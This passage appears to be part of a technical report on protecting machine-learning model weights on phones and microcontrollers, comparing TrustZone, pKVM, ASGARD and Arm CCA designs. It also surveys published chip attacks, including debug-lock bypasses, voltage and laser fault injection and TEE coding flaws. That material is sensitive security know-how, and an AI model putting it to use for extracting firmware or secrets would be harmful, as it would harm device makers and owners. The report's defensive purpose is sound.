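| New privileged code | 112 lines in the secure kernel | A monitor of about 4,500 lines at EL2 and EL3 |
| Inference program in the secure world | llama.cpp with about 2,200 added lines | Its own, about 8,300 lines |
| NPU driver for secure jobs | A small one in the secure world | Android's, in a sandbox |
| Slowdown of other programs | Up to 6.7% while it loads the model and processes a prompt | 2.46% on average while protection is on |
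| When memory is short | Linux moves data to extend the block; TZ-LLM releases memory from one end | Linux can supply any free page; FlexServe can release any page |

FlexServe's inference program is smaller than TZ-LLM's, partly because it supports only Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. But a flaw in FlexServe's monitor would be more serious than one in TZ-LLM's driver, because the monitor runs at EL2 and EL3, where code can override Android's kernel.

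The teams measured similar slowdowns from stage-2 tables but drew different conclusions. Wang and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.0% and a maximum of 9.8% on common app tasks. They preferred TZ-LLM's memory copying because its overhead ends once the model has loaded. Wu and colleagues found a similar average and considered it acceptable if the tables were turned off between uses. On a phone with pKVM, Android already runs under stage-2 tables, so the extra slowdown may be smaller. But FlexServe's monitor would then have to share EL2 with Google's hypervisor, which could be a harder problem than the slowdown.

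A memory shortage slows TZ-LLM more. On a board with nearly full memory, its time to first token for 128-token prompts was 22.2% to 55.3% longer than that of the unprotected model loaded from storage. Prompts of this length need enough CPU work to compete with memory copying, but not enough NPU work to hide the delay.

These papers do not compare the two systems directly. Wu and colleagues used an improved design resembling TZ-LLM as a baseline, but they built it themselves. FlexServe looks like the better choice for a phone that runs many apps and several models. TZ-LLM is easier to justify on a device with one model and memory to spare, where its smaller amount of privileged code matters more.

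### From development boards to phones

Moving either prototype from its development board to a phone would require the chip maker's help. Rockchip's NPU software is closed and runs each model as a black box, so Wu and colleagues couldn't add their loading method to it. They relied instead on a community project that had worked out how to make the NPU multiply matrices. They also had to switch between page tables during a job, because the board's SMMU can address only 4 GB at a time.

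Wang and colleagues built their small secure driver only for Rockchip, but they examined the open-source Linux driver for Qualcomm's NPUs and concluded that they could extract one from it too. Apple's Secure Enclave already uses the iPhone's neural engine for Face ID, so Wu and colleagues' claim that existing mobile devices always assign the NPU to the normal world is true of TrustZone phones at most.

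A company that wants to protect a model this way should ask the chip maker whether secure software can take over the NPU while the phone is running and limit the memory that the NPU reads. It also needs documentation for starting NPU jobs without the vendor's full software. If the chip maker won't provide these, the company may have more success with a design like ASGARD, which gives the accelerator to a protected virtual machine instead of the secure world.

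## Running the model in a protected virtual machine

Running a model in a protected virtual machine avoids the secure world's small memory and allows the model to use the chip maker's ordinary Linux drivers, but the developer has to trust a hypervisor and the operating system inside the virtual machine.

### How the hypervisor hides memory

Linux's standard hypervisor, KVM, turns off its stage-2 page tables while the main operating system is running, so that system can read every virtual machine's memory. According to Android's documentation, pKVM, Google's protected version, keeps them on while Android is running.

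pKVM records an owner for every page of memory:

1. At boot, Android owns everything except the hypervisor's own memory.
2. When an app starts a protected virtual machine, Android donates pages to it, and the hypervisor blocks those pages in Android's stage-2 table.
3. If Android then tries to read a donated page, the hypervisor refuses, and the program responsible or the whole kernel may crash.
4. When the virtual machine stops, the hypervisor wipes the pages and returns them.

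The donated pages can be anywhere in memory, as in FlexServe, so Linux doesn't have to clear a contiguous block. But Android can't move them to storage, so an 8 GB model would take up 8 GB of memory for as long as it stayed loaded. If memory runs short, Android may shut down the virtual machine.

Even with its own reads blocked, Android could get another part of the phone to read the virtual machine's memory. To prevent this, pKVM requires an SMMU or similar unit in front of every device that uses DMA. It also intercepts Android's calls to the secure world, which can read all of the normal world's memory and might have no record of which pages Android has given away. If a call uses Arm's standard format for sharing memory, pKVM checks that Android has the right to share those pages. It forwards calls it doesn't recognise and relies on the phone's firmware to handle them safely.

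Each protected virtual machine also has a 32-byte secret that Android cannot read. In Android 14, the secret depends on the phone, the system image and the code in the virtual machine, according to Android's API guide. The model's software can derive an encryption key from this secret and use it to store the weights encrypted on the phone between uses. Altered software gets a different secret and can't decrypt the weights. The same is true of software changed by a legitimate app update, so the developer may have to deliver the model again after each update. An attacker who controls Android can also replace the encrypted storage with an older copy.

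### Which phones support it and who may use it

Most phones that launch with Android 16 support the Android Virtualization Framework, Google's software for creating these virtual machines, according to Android Authority's *Qualcomm's new Snapdragon chip misses out on one of Android 16's best* (2025). Support is less consistent on older phones. Android Authority's *Android's Linux Terminal arrives on the Galaxy Z Flip 7* (2025) reports that Samsung disabled the framework on otherwise compatible phones until its One UI 8 software. Google left it off by default on the Pixel 6, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Getting started with Android Virtualization Framework*.

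A phone can support protected virtual machines even if it can't run Android's Linux Terminal app. The app needs an unprotected virtual machine, whose memory Android can read, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip offers only protected ones. The app therefore fails on the Galaxy S26 Ultra, as Android Authority's *Here's which Samsung Galaxy S26 phones support Android's Linux terminal* (2026) found. A model needs only the protected kind, and Android's programming interface reports support for each kind separately.

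The permission that Android reserves for preinstalled apps is a bigger obstacle for most developers. A developer can grant it to any app on a test phone but not on a customer's phone. A company that wants to protect its model this way therefore needs a phone maker to preinstall its app.

Google already protects some of its own models this way, running the classifiers for Play Protect's live threat detection, which looks for harmful apps, in a protected virtual machine, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Use cases*. The virtual machine creates a key pair, and a Google server checks its attestation before encrypting the protections for that key. Google says this stops attackers from reverse-engineering the protections, even on rooted phones. This example is better evidence for model developers than Face ID, because here the attackers include the person holding the phone.

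In October 2026 Google announced a broader system called AISeal. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes it as a vault for personal data, such as what an assistant learns from someone's emails and calendar. AISeal uses pKVM to protect that data even if Android is compromised. It would help outside developers hide their weights only if Google let other companies put their models in the vault.

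Android's guide lists memory, processor cores and encrypted storage among the options for a virtual machine, but not an NPU. A model that uses only these options has to run on the CPU. Moon and colleagues designed ASGARD to remove that limit.

### ASGARD gives the virtual machine an NPU

ASGARD extends pKVM on a board with a Rockchip RK3588S chip. The virtual machine runs Rockchip's own NPU driver, unmodified, and controls the NPU directly. To make this safe, the hypervisor follows three rules:

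- Only the hypervisor controls the stage-2 tables, the SMMUs and the NPU's reset switch. It takes control of them during secure boot, before any attacker can interfere.
- Only one virtual machine can use the NPU at a time. While it does, the NPU can read that machine's memory, and no other device can.
- The hypervisor resets the NPU at every handover, so the next user can't find leftover weights.

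Moon and colleagues added two calls, one to acquire the NPU and one to release it. Each took less than 0.04 milliseconds, compared with the 32 milliseconds that TZ-LLM reports for moving a similar NPU between two full drivers. The calls are fast partly because Android's driver sets up the NPU's power and clock at boot and the virtual machine never changes them. The measurement doesn't include any work Android's driver might need to do before its next job.

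Android can take back the NPU or the memory at any time, but the hypervisor first wipes the memory and resets the NPU. The owner can therefore interrupt the model but can't read it that way.

### Trimming the trusted code

Running Linux in the same virtual machine as the weights adds a lot of code to the TCB. Moon and colleagues started with the kernel of Microdroid, a small version of Android that Google supplies for virtual machines, and turned off 471 of its 915 options. They removed networking, debugging and barriers between users, which are unnecessary when only one program runs. They kept protections against outside attacks, even though one added over 3 MB.

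| Part of the image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, including the NPU's kernel driver | 17.5 MB | 7.9 MB |
| Programs and libraries | 10.5 MB | 9.5 MB |
| Total | 28.0 MB | 17.4 MB |

Nearly a third of the final image is Rockchip's closed-source software for running networks on the NPU. The developer can't inspect or shrink this software. The whole image is much larger than a secure-world operating system, which took 1.5 MB on one older Pixel phone and 0.21 MB on a Samsung Galaxy S7.

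The hypervisor grew less, from 12,000 lines of code to a little over 14,000. Most of the addition is a driver for the SMMU. Moon and colleagues avoided adding about 13,000 more lines by leaving power and clock management to Android. This is safe on their chip because the SMMU and the NPU share a power supply, so Android can't turn off the SMMU and leave the NPU running. Anyone moving ASGARD to another chip would have to check that its SMMU and NPU also share a power supply.

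### Fewer trips back to Android

An NPU can't perform every operation in a neural network. When it reaches one it doesn't support, it sends an interrupt so the CPU can take over. Android handles interrupts for the whole phone, so the processor has to leave the virtual machine, let Android handle the interrupt, and then return to the virtual machine. This made interrupt delivery 3.7 times slower than without protection.

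ASGARD reduces these exits by running every step that is ready for the NPU, then every step that is ready for the CPU, and repeating until the network is finished. Suppose a network has six independent branches, each with one step that needs the CPU. The usual order finishes one branch before starting the next, so the NPU stops six times. ASGARD runs the NPU's part of every branch first, then all six CPU steps together.

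The table shows the effect on the six models that Moon and colleagues tested. The added time is relative to an unprotected model on the same NPU.

| Model | Exits, usual order | Exits, grouped | Added time, usual order | Added time, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 1 | 1 | 1.39% | No change in order |
| InceptionV3 | 10 | 10 | 2.62% | No change in order |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 | 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
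| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 | 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 | 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 | 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

The protected SSD-MobileNetV1, which finds objects in images, was slightly faster than the unprotected version. The unprotected version apparently ran in the usual order and would probably also benefit from grouping, so this result doesn't show that protection speeds up a model.

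In a separate test that included handing over the NPU, ASGARD added 2.01% to MobileNetV1's running time. ASGARD was 4.3 times faster than a simulated version of ShadowNet, which spends much of its time disguising and restoring data. Neither result includes the time to send input and output between Android and the virtual machine.

All these models are small. Their weights and intermediate results took at most about 55 MB, and the text models processed only 16 tokens. Exits should matter less for a large language model, which spends far longer on each token. If it generates four tokens per second, a hundred interrupts per token at less than 0.04 milliseconds each would take under 2% of its time. Loading several gigabytes of weights would probably cause a longer delay, and ASGARD has no method like TZ-LLM's for hiding it.

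### What ASGARD leaves open

ASGARD shares pKVM's weakness to physical attacks, and Android's control of interrupts may also allow a software attack. A compromised Android could send a false interrupt, which might make the model's software continue before the NPU had finished. In the worst case, the next layer would receive input so simple that its output revealed its weights. Moon and colleagues think extracting a whole model this way would be difficult because its many layers would scramble the result. They suggest having the hypervisor verify each interrupt, which seems worth doing for a valuable model.

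A company can't add ASGARD to a finished phone, because the hypervisor is part of the signed system. The phone maker would have to write new SMMU and reset code for each chip. On the Pixel 6, for example, only the secure world can reset the NPU, so the hypervisor would need extra code to request a reset.

### Realms check every memory access in hardware

In Arm's CCA, every block of physical memory belongs to one of four worlds. Whenever software reads or writes memory, the hardware compares the world the processor is in with the world that owns the block. Arm calls this the granule protection check. Abdollahi and colleagues give the rules:

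| Software running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | Yes | No | No | No |
| Secure world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The monitor in the root world assigns each block to a world and can reassign it while the phone is running. A second program, the Realm Management Monitor, runs inside the realm world. Android's hypervisor still decides how much memory and processor time each realm gets, but the Realm Management Monitor prevents it from reading the realm's contents.

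Abdollahi and colleagues built a system that attests a realm before sending it the weights:

1. An app downloads a public realm image, which contains an operating system and the program that will run the model, but no weights.
2. Android's hypervisor copies the image into the realm and activates it. After that, the hypervisor can't add anything.
3. The realm opens an encrypted connection to the model provider.
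4. The Realm Management Monitor produces an attestation report on the realm's initial contents and the phone's firmware, and the realm forwards it.
5. If the provider accepts the report, it sends the model through the encrypted connection.

### What the simulated tests measured

The Imperial College London team ran eight models on Arm's software simulator because they had no access to CCA hardware. The smallest was a 9 MB image classifier and the largest was TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion weights. TinyLlama's file was 1.17 GB, and the team gave its realm 2 GB of memory.

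The team counted processor instructions in a realm and in an ordinary virtual machine, and the realm needed 17% to 22% more. TinyLlama, for example, took 97.4 billion instructions in the realm and 81.9 billion in the ordinary virtual machine. Most of the extra work came from interrupts, including the regular timer signals that let an operating system switch between tasks. Each interrupt has to pass through the Realm Management Monitor before Android's hypervisor can handle it. Passing data in and out also had a relatively high overhead, but it was a tiny part of the total.

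These figures measure overhead in instructions, not time. Arm's simulator counts instructions accurately but doesn't reproduce the behaviour of caches and memory, so it can't show how long each instruction would take. This is a serious limitation for language models, whose speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can read the weights. The count also leaves out any delay from encrypting memory. Because the baseline was already a virtual machine, the overhead compared with an ordinary app could be higher.

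The success rate of membership inference fell by an average of 8.3 percentage points across the study's two image networks. The team did not run that attack on TinyLlama or the other language models.

Every test used the CPU. Arm plans to let realms control devices such as NPUs, and Moon and colleagues say that ASGARD's method could work inside the Realm Management Monitor. Until realms can use an NPU, a large model in a realm would process prompts slowly.

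### Samsung's tests and the missing hardware

Samsung's researchers were still using an emulator in June 2026. Ozkan and Jeong (2026), in *From Pixels To Agents*, report tests with Islet, Samsung's open-source software for CCA, running on the QEMU emulator:

- Running a model took up to 10% longer.
- Loading a model took up to 90% longer, because Android's hypervisor and the Realm Management Monitor have to exchange many calls to hand over the memory.
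- Sending messages in and out took up to ten times as long, though keeping one connection open reduced the delay.

The team cut the loading overhead by 80% by placing the model in the realm's memory during system setup. This works only for a single model of known size. It also presumably keeps that memory reserved from then on, which removes much of a realm's advantage over the secure world.

Abdollahi and colleagues warn that QEMU isn't designed to predict performance either, so the 10% figure is no more reliable than their own 22%. The loading result is probably more useful as a warning, because it has a clear cause that would also exist on real chips.

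One of the largest phone makers relied on an emulator in mid-2026, which suggests that phones with working realms were rare or nonexistent, though it doesn't prove that no chip had shipped. Before planning a product around realms, a developer should ask the chip maker whether the processor has the hardware check, and the phone maker whether its firmware lets apps create realms. Android at least allows for realms in its definition of a protected virtual machine, which includes one that runs in the realm world.

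### More flexibility, more code to trust

On a phone with pKVM, the developer has to trust the hypervisor, the Linux system in the virtual machine and the whole secure world. That is more code than the developer has to trust in a TrustZone design. With a realm, the developer no longer has to trust the secure world but does have to trust the two monitors, which are small. Researchers have used mathematical proofs to check parts of the Realm Management Monitor.

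Counting lines of code exaggerates the danger from the extra Linux system. Android's kernel handles every app and device on the phone, while the virtual machine's kernel handles one program and a few channels to the outside. If an attacker breaks into the virtual machine's kernel, the hypervisor should still protect the rest of the phone, whereas a break into the secure world's kernel could expose payment keys as well as the model. Phone makers therefore take less risk when they let another company's code run in a virtual machine than in the secure world.

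A flaw in the hypervisor would be much worse, because it could expose every protected virtual machine on every phone running the same version. In August 2025 pKVM passed SESIP Level 5, a security certification that includes the highest grade of penetration testing under the international Common Criteria standard. Google's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software to Achieve Prestigious SESIP Level* says phone makers will have to use isolation of the same standard for various security jobs.

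The certificate is good evidence of pKVM's security, but it doesn't cover changes such as ASGARD's SMMU driver, the software inside the virtual machine, or Qualcomm's Gunyah hypervisor. A developer who supports both Pixel and Snapdragon phones depends on two hypervisors, and a thief needs a flaw in only one of them to steal the model.

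## Protecting models on microcontrollers

A microcontroller combines a processor, working memory and usually flash storage on one cheap chip, with kilobytes to a few megabytes of memory and storage in total. It runs a single program, called firmware, and the model is stored beside it in flash. It has no hypervisor and far too little memory for a virtual machine. Microcontrollers run small neural networks that recognise a spoken command or detect a failing motor bearing from its sound.

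The company that builds the product usually writes the firmware and sets the chip's locks, so it doesn't need a phone maker's permission to put a model in the secure world. But the product's owner can open the case and connect cheap tools to the chip's pins. Physical attacks are therefore the main threat to models on microcontrollers, whereas designs for phones mostly don't try to stop them.

### TrustZone-M splits the address map

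Many newer Arm microcontrollers have TrustZone-M, a version of TrustZone for small processors such as the Cortex-M33. It has the same secure and normal worlds as TrustZone on a phone, but no secure monitor to switch between them. Instead, the processor is in the secure world whenever it runs code from a secure address, and in the normal world otherwise.

The chip's designer fixes part of the address map, and secure firmware sets the rest at startup. Each address is one of three kinds:

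- **Secure.** Only the secure world can read or change it.
- **Non-secure.** Both worlds can use it.
- **Non-secure callable.** This is a small part of secure memory that holds the entry points.

The ordinary application can enter secure code only at a special instruction, called a secure gateway, in the callable range. A jump to any other secure address causes a fault, so the application can't start a secure function halfway through, for example just after a signature check.

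On a microcontroller, a call into the secure world takes a few clock cycles, whereas on a phone it has to go through a kernel driver and the monitor. Microcontrollers can often divide memory in steps of a few kilobytes or less, so the secure world can have as much as the model needs.

TrustZone-M protects the weights from an attacker who takes over the application, for example through a flaw in its networking code. It doesn't encrypt the flash or stop a debugger with access to the secure world, so the chip's locks have to block flash reads and debugger access.

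### Readout protection and debug locks

Readout protection stops anyone from using a chip's debug port to copy the flash. Obermaier and Tatschner, in *Shedding too much Light on a Microcontroller's Firmware Protection*, a 2017 study of ST's widely used STM32 chips, describe three levels:

- Level 0 gives a debugger full access and is meant for development.
- Level 1 leaves the port on but blocks the flash once a debugger uses it to reach the rest of the chip. Going back to Level 0 erases the flash.
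- Level 2 turns the port off, supposedly for good.

STM32 chips with TrustZone-M add a Level 0.5, which lets a debugger see only the normal world.

Many companies stop at Level 1 because they want to examine faulty products that customers return, and ST can't analyse a defective chip at Level 2. Others stopped there by accident because a popular debugging program had a "lock" command that set only Level 1, and some developers believed it had locked their chips completely. Obermaier submitted a patch that added Level 2.

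### Models in a separate flash chip

A model too large for the internal flash is stored in a separate flash chip, which an attacker can remove and read. Some microcontrollers therefore have an engine that decrypts data from external flash as the processor reads it. The decrypted weights never cross the wires between the chips, and the processor can use the model without first copying all of it into RAM.

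These engines often use AES in counter mode. From the key, the address and a nonce, the engine computes a pad K, and combines it with the stored data by XOR, an operation that undoes itself when repeated. This is fast, but a developer who installs a new model at the same address with the same key and nonce reuses the pad. If P₁ and P₂ are the two models and C₁ and C₂ their encrypted forms, then

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

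Each release needs a new key or nonce. If two releases share both, a thief who saved both encrypted files can work out the difference between the models without the key, and one who already has the old model can recover the new one. As in Thistle's design, the file also needs a separate check for tampering.

Raspberry Pi's RP2350 is a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, it decrypts firmware from external flash into on-chip memory at startup. Raspberry Pi says this covers data as well as code, so it can protect a model, but the model then has to fit in working memory with everything else. The related RP2354 has 2 MB of flash inside the chip package for another 20 cents, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*. This makes the wires to the flash harder to reach, but it doesn't replace encryption.

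### Breaks through the debug port

Obermaier and Tatschner broke the protection of ST's entry-level STM32F0 chips in three ways, all with cheap equipment.

Level 1 blocks access to the flash but not to the working memory. The researchers read that memory at many precisely timed moments while the firmware computed a checksum of itself, and worked out the firmware from the intermediate results. This recovered about seven bytes a minute, so extracting a 200 KB model would take about 20 days. They suspect the weakness affects every STM32 at Level 1.

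A timing flaw in the debug port was much worse. The lock closed two clock cycles too late, so a debugger could sometimes read a few bytes of flash first. By repeating this, the researchers copied 45 bytes per second, which would yield the same model in about 75 minutes. Their tests on a few samples suggested other STM32 series might not have this flaw.

Level 2 blocks both attacks, but it can be reversed. The chip stores its level in 16 bits. One pattern means Level 0, one means Level 2, and the other 65,534 mean Level 1, so changing any single bit of the Level 2 pattern reopens the debug port. The researchers changed a bit by exposing an opened chip to ultraviolet light for a few hours, and in the best case they damaged none of the firmware. Treating every unknown pattern as Level 2 would have been safer, as they point out, but chips already on sale can't be changed that way.

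### Breaks by disturbing the chip

Most later breaks use fault injection, which disturbs a chip's voltage, clock or circuits to make it skip or corrupt a security check. An attacker needs physical access to the chip but often doesn't have to open it. The 2019 CCC conference talk *TrustZone-M(eh)* promised to use about $5 of equipment to break the reference secure bootloader of Microchip's SAM L11, one of the first chips with TrustZone-M.

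In *Debug Resurrection on nRF52 Series* (2020), the pseudonymous researcher LimitedResults bypassed the debug lock on Nordic's popular nRF52 Bluetooth chips by causing a fault at startup. CNX Software's *Nordic Semi nRF52 WiSoCs are Susceptible to Debug Resurrection using APProtect Bypass* reports that the attack permanently re-enabled the debug port on a development kit and a Bluetooth mouse. A debugger could then read the flash memory, including any model stored there. Nordic Semiconductor's *Informational Notice* (2020) lists all versions of the series as affected.

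The flaw was in the silicon, so no update could repair chips already in use. Nordic later released new revisions. According to its *Working with the nRF52 Series' improved APPROTECT*, these leave the factory with the port locked, and opening it requires erasing the chip. Meanwhile, the attack became easier to carry out. Hackster's *Aaron Christophel's Open Source Tool Unprotects, Reads, and Flashes Any nRF52* describes a free program that performs it using another low-cost microcontroller and a few components.

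Chip makers responded to single-fault attacks by duplicating security settings. On NXP's LPC55S chips, firmware writes important settings to two registers, so a fault that makes the processor skip one write leaves a mismatch. *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* (Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi, 2023) describes an attack that gets around this with several coordinated faults. TU Darmstadt, the researchers' university, says the attack took half a day on average to reach secure memory, including the search for the right fault settings. The researchers' slides list reading secret keys among the consequences. Duplication still stops the simplest attacks, but half a day is a short delay for someone stealing a product's model.

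That search for settings has since become faster. *Hardware voltage glitching with success in seconds* (Laskov, 2026) describes GlitchLab, a system from the test-equipment company Keysight that uses the results of earlier attempts to choose each new one. It made an STM32F4 accept a wrong password in 34 to 142 seconds. The target was a practice board for such attacks, so a finished product would probably take longer.

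### The RP2350 challenge

The RP2350 has TrustZone-M, secure boot and detectors that halt the chip when they detect a voltage disturbance. In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory, which holds keys and security settings. After a month with no winner, Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year, and then received four valid entries. Hextree, a security firm it had hired, found a fifth attack. Raspberry Pi published the results in January 2025 in *Security through transparency*. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, describes all five attacks.

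| Found by | Access needed | Result | Fixed in the A4 revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Control of the power to one pin | Debugging back on, secret readable | Yes |
| Marius Muench | Control of the supply voltage, and USB | Unsigned code runs | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Chip ground open, home-built laser | Unsigned code passes the signature check | Yes |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses over the chip, and USB | A locked page of secrets stays open | Yes |
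| IOActive | Laboratory ion beam on the exposed chip | Partial contents of the secret memory | No |

IOActive's method shows whether at least one bit in each neighbouring pair is a 1. A developer can defeat the current version by storing every secret bit as either 01 or 10, because the method gives the same result for both.

The contest led Raspberry Pi to lower its estimates of how well the detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults, and how much a laser attack costs.

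The A4 revision of the RP2350 came out in mid-2025, and the security laboratory Ledger Donjon broke it in September 2026. *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes using a laser to restore secure debugging on a chip whose owner had permanently disabled it. The chip's designers had left a register that can override the permanent setting, and the laser changed two bits in it. The team then halted the chip before the firmware could lock the page of memory holding the secret, and read it. The attack required opening the chip and using about $250,000 of equipment.

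Raspberry Pi's second contest offers $20,000 for recovering the firmware decryption key from the chip's power draw. After almost six months without a winner, the company removed some of the defences to make the task easier and later extended the deadline to 31 October 2026.

### Attacks from the normal world

Software attacks on TrustZone-M matter more for devices on a network, since the attacker doesn't need to touch the chip. Barbosa, Rodrigues and colleagues explain in *BUSted Second Stop!* that people had thought timing attacks unlikely on microcontrollers because the chips are so simple.

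The BUSted attack, which Rodrigues, Oliveira and Pinto published in 2024, exploits the bus that the processor shares with DMA. When secure code uses memory, it can delay a DMA transfer that the normal world has set up. Code in the normal world can measure these delays and infer what the secure code is doing. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a smart lock. *M-Step*, a 2026 follow-up by Rodrigues, Bognar and colleagues, presents a tool that runs secure code one instruction at a time, so an attacker can observe it in much finer detail.

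Arm replied that BUSted is not a failure of the architecture and would work on any code whose path depends on a secret, according to Computing's *Side-channel attack on Cortex-M based systems not indicative of architectural flaws*. This is fairly reassuring for models, because ordinary inference code performs the same steps whatever the weights are, so its timing should reveal the network's structure but not its weights. Code that skips zero weights to save time would leak more.

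### A layout for a 300 KB model

Suppose a product has a chip with TrustZone-M, 1,024 KB of internal flash and 256 KB of working memory. Its model has 300,000 weights at 8 bits each and needs 90 KB for intermediate results. The flash could be divided like this:

| Contents | Size | Kind of address |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code | 64 KB | Secure |
| Secure firmware, including the inference program | 124 KB | Secure |
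| Entry points | 4 KB | Non-secure callable |
| Model | 320 KB | Secure |
| Application | 192 KB | Non-secure |
| Space for a downloaded update | 320 KB | Non-secure, except during installation |

The secure world gets half of the working memory, 128 KB. It also has to hold the intermediate results, because they can reveal a lot about the weights.

Each chip has its own key, which the secure world can use. Ideally the hardware passes this key straight to the encryption engine, so even secure software can't read it. If the boot code has to read the key, it should do so once and then lock it until the next restart. However, the A4 break shows that an attacker may be able to gain access before the code locks the key.

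If the developer stores the weights unencrypted and relies on readout protection, any of the flash-reading attacks above yields the model. Encrypting the weights with the chip's key prevents an attacker from recovering the model from a copy of the flash alone. The decrypted model wouldn't fit in the secure working memory, so the firmware decrypts it in pieces each time the model runs. With an engine that handles 10 MB per second, this adds 30 milliseconds per run, a small delay for a sensor that runs its model once a second. An attacker with secure debug access could still collect the pieces from working memory.

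The application can make three calls: to classify an input, get the model's version, or request the installation of an update. Classification returns only a label. No call returns intermediate results or decrypts data that the application supplies.

The secure firmware has to check every address it receives from the application. If the application could pass the address of the weights as its input, it might learn about them from the model's outputs, and a function that writes its result to any address it is given could overwrite secure memory. Arm's processors have an instruction that checks whether an address is in secure or non-secure memory. After this check, the firmware should copy the input into secure memory before using it, because an interrupt or a DMA transfer could still change the original.

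An update works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the new model with a data key and signs the encrypted file together with its version number and the type of chip. The private signing key never goes into a product.
2. The application downloads the file, along with the data key wrapped for this chip, and asks for installation.
3. The secure firmware makes the download space secure, so the application can't swap the file after the check.
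4. The firmware checks the signature with a public key whose hash is in the fuses, and compares the version with a counter that can only go up.
5. It unwraps the data key, decrypts the model piece by piece, encrypts each piece again with the chip's own key and writes it to the model's space.
6. It runs the new model on a stored example. If the answer is right, it raises the counter and returns the download space to the application.

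If the power fails during the fifth step, the downloaded file is still there and the firmware can start that step again.

Before sale, the company should set the strongest readout protection and turn off any boot mode it doesn't need. Hextree's attack on the RP2350, for example, depends on a USB boot mode that a developer can disable. Obermaier and Tatschner also recommend that the firmware check at every start that the protection is still at the expected level, and restore it if it isn't.

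### Which world owns a small NPU

Some microcontrollers now include a small NPU, such as Arm's Ethos-U55. As on a phone, the normal world must not control the NPU while the NPU can read the weights.

The simplest approach is to assign the NPU permanently to the secure world, which is practical on a sensor with only one model. The secure firmware should also accept NPU instructions only from the signed model file, because the instructions contain addresses, and an application that could supply its own instructions would control what the NPU reads and writes.

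If the application has its own neural network, it can send its inputs through the secure firmware. Alternatively, the secure and non-secure worlds can take turns using the NPU, with a reset at each handover, as in ASGARD. On the Ethos-U55, software already resets the NPU to change its security setting.

Microcontrollers with NPUs may also depend more on external memory. ST's STM32N6 has an NPU but no internal flash for firmware, so the model has to be stored on another chip and needs encryption.

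### When a break costs more than the model

Chip makers usually respond to these breaks by saying that no chip is unbreakable and that certified parts make attacks more expensive. Under PSA Certified, a scheme that Arm helped to found, laboratories test chips against software attacks at Level 2 and also against physical attacks at Level 3. The RP2350 gives the argument some support, although it is an example of public testing, not certification. Several attacks on the first version used modest equipment, while the published break of the A4 used a laboratory. That doesn't prove cheaper equipment would fail against the A4, and a laboratory that already owns a laser can attack the next chip for little more than the cost of its staff's time.

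A competitor has no reason to pay more for a stolen model than it would cost to build a similar one. Suppose an engineer could train a comparable wake-word detector from public recordings in a month, for perhaps $15,000. A laboratory attack on a well-protected chip would cost more, so the protection is good enough. An old nRF52 gives too little protection, because the attack takes only a few cheap parts and a published program. The same reasoning applies to most gesture, speech-command and person detectors, for which training data is easy to get.

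If a model was trained on ten years of recordings from a company's own turbines, a competitor might need a decade and millions of dollars to collect the same data, so $250,000 of equipment is cheap by comparison. A microcontroller with a published record like these should not be the only protection for such a model. The company could run the model on a server and have the sensor send its measurements there, or supply the device only to customers whose contracts let the company keep control of the hardware.

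## Software flaws that have opened mobile secure worlds

Researchers have broken into phones' secure worlds many times without using lasers or voltage glitches. Most of these attacks exploited ordinary programming mistakes in trusted applications, secure kernels and boot code, so an owner may be able to repeat them with only a rooted phone or a USB cable. Developers can use the published cases to decide which phones should receive a model.

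### The common mistakes

In *SoK*, Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues (2020) collected 207 reports of flaws in TrustZone TEEs from 2013 to mid-2018. The TEEs came mainly from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro. Of the 124 flaws with an entry in the public CVE database, the team rated 53 as critical, which normally means that an attacker could take over the secure world, the normal world or both. Qualcomm's TEE accounted for 92 of the 124, but Qualcomm may simply have reported its flaws more diligently.

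The survey divides the problems into architectural weaknesses, coding mistakes, and hardware behaviour that leaks or corrupts secrets. Its counts of coding mistakes are below, along with what each kind of mistake could give a model thief.

| Mistake | Reports | What a model thief could get |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted application doesn't check a request properly | 62 | That application's memory, including the weights if it runs the model |
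| The secure kernel doesn't check a trusted application's request | 52 | The memory of every trusted application |
| Memory protection is set up wrongly | 32 | A way into the secure world, or from one part of it to another |
| A security mechanism, such as encryption or a signature check, is faulty | 11 | Keys, or a phone that starts altered software |
| Two programs interfere with each other's timing | 11 | A way around a check |
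| A peripheral is set up wrongly | 8 | Data that passes through the peripheral |
| The boot code doesn't check its input | 5 | Control of the secure world from startup |
| Running time depends on a secret | 4 | Encryption keys |
| The secure monitor doesn't check a request | 2 | Everything on the main processor |

Nearly two-thirds of these reports concern unchecked input. An attacker who takes over one trusted application can't necessarily read another's keys, and usually needs a second flaw, in the secure kernel, to do so.

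Weak architecture made that second step easier. Qualcomm's TEE let every trusted application use all 69 of the kernel's system calls. Trustonic's TEE loaded every trusted application at the same address, so an attacker always knew where to find its code. Qualcomm's TEE randomised these addresses, as modern operating systems do, but with only about 9 bits of randomness, or 512 possible positions. Beniamini (2017), writing for Google's Project Zero, also found that both companies' TEEs lagged behind modern operating systems.

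### A type check that developers forget

Many requests go unchecked because of the design of GlobalPlatform's programming interface, which lets developers write one trusted application for several TEEs. A request can carry up to four parameters, each either a number or a reference to a block of memory. The caller labels each parameter with its type, and the trusted application should compare that label with the type it expects, but the interface doesn't enforce this check.

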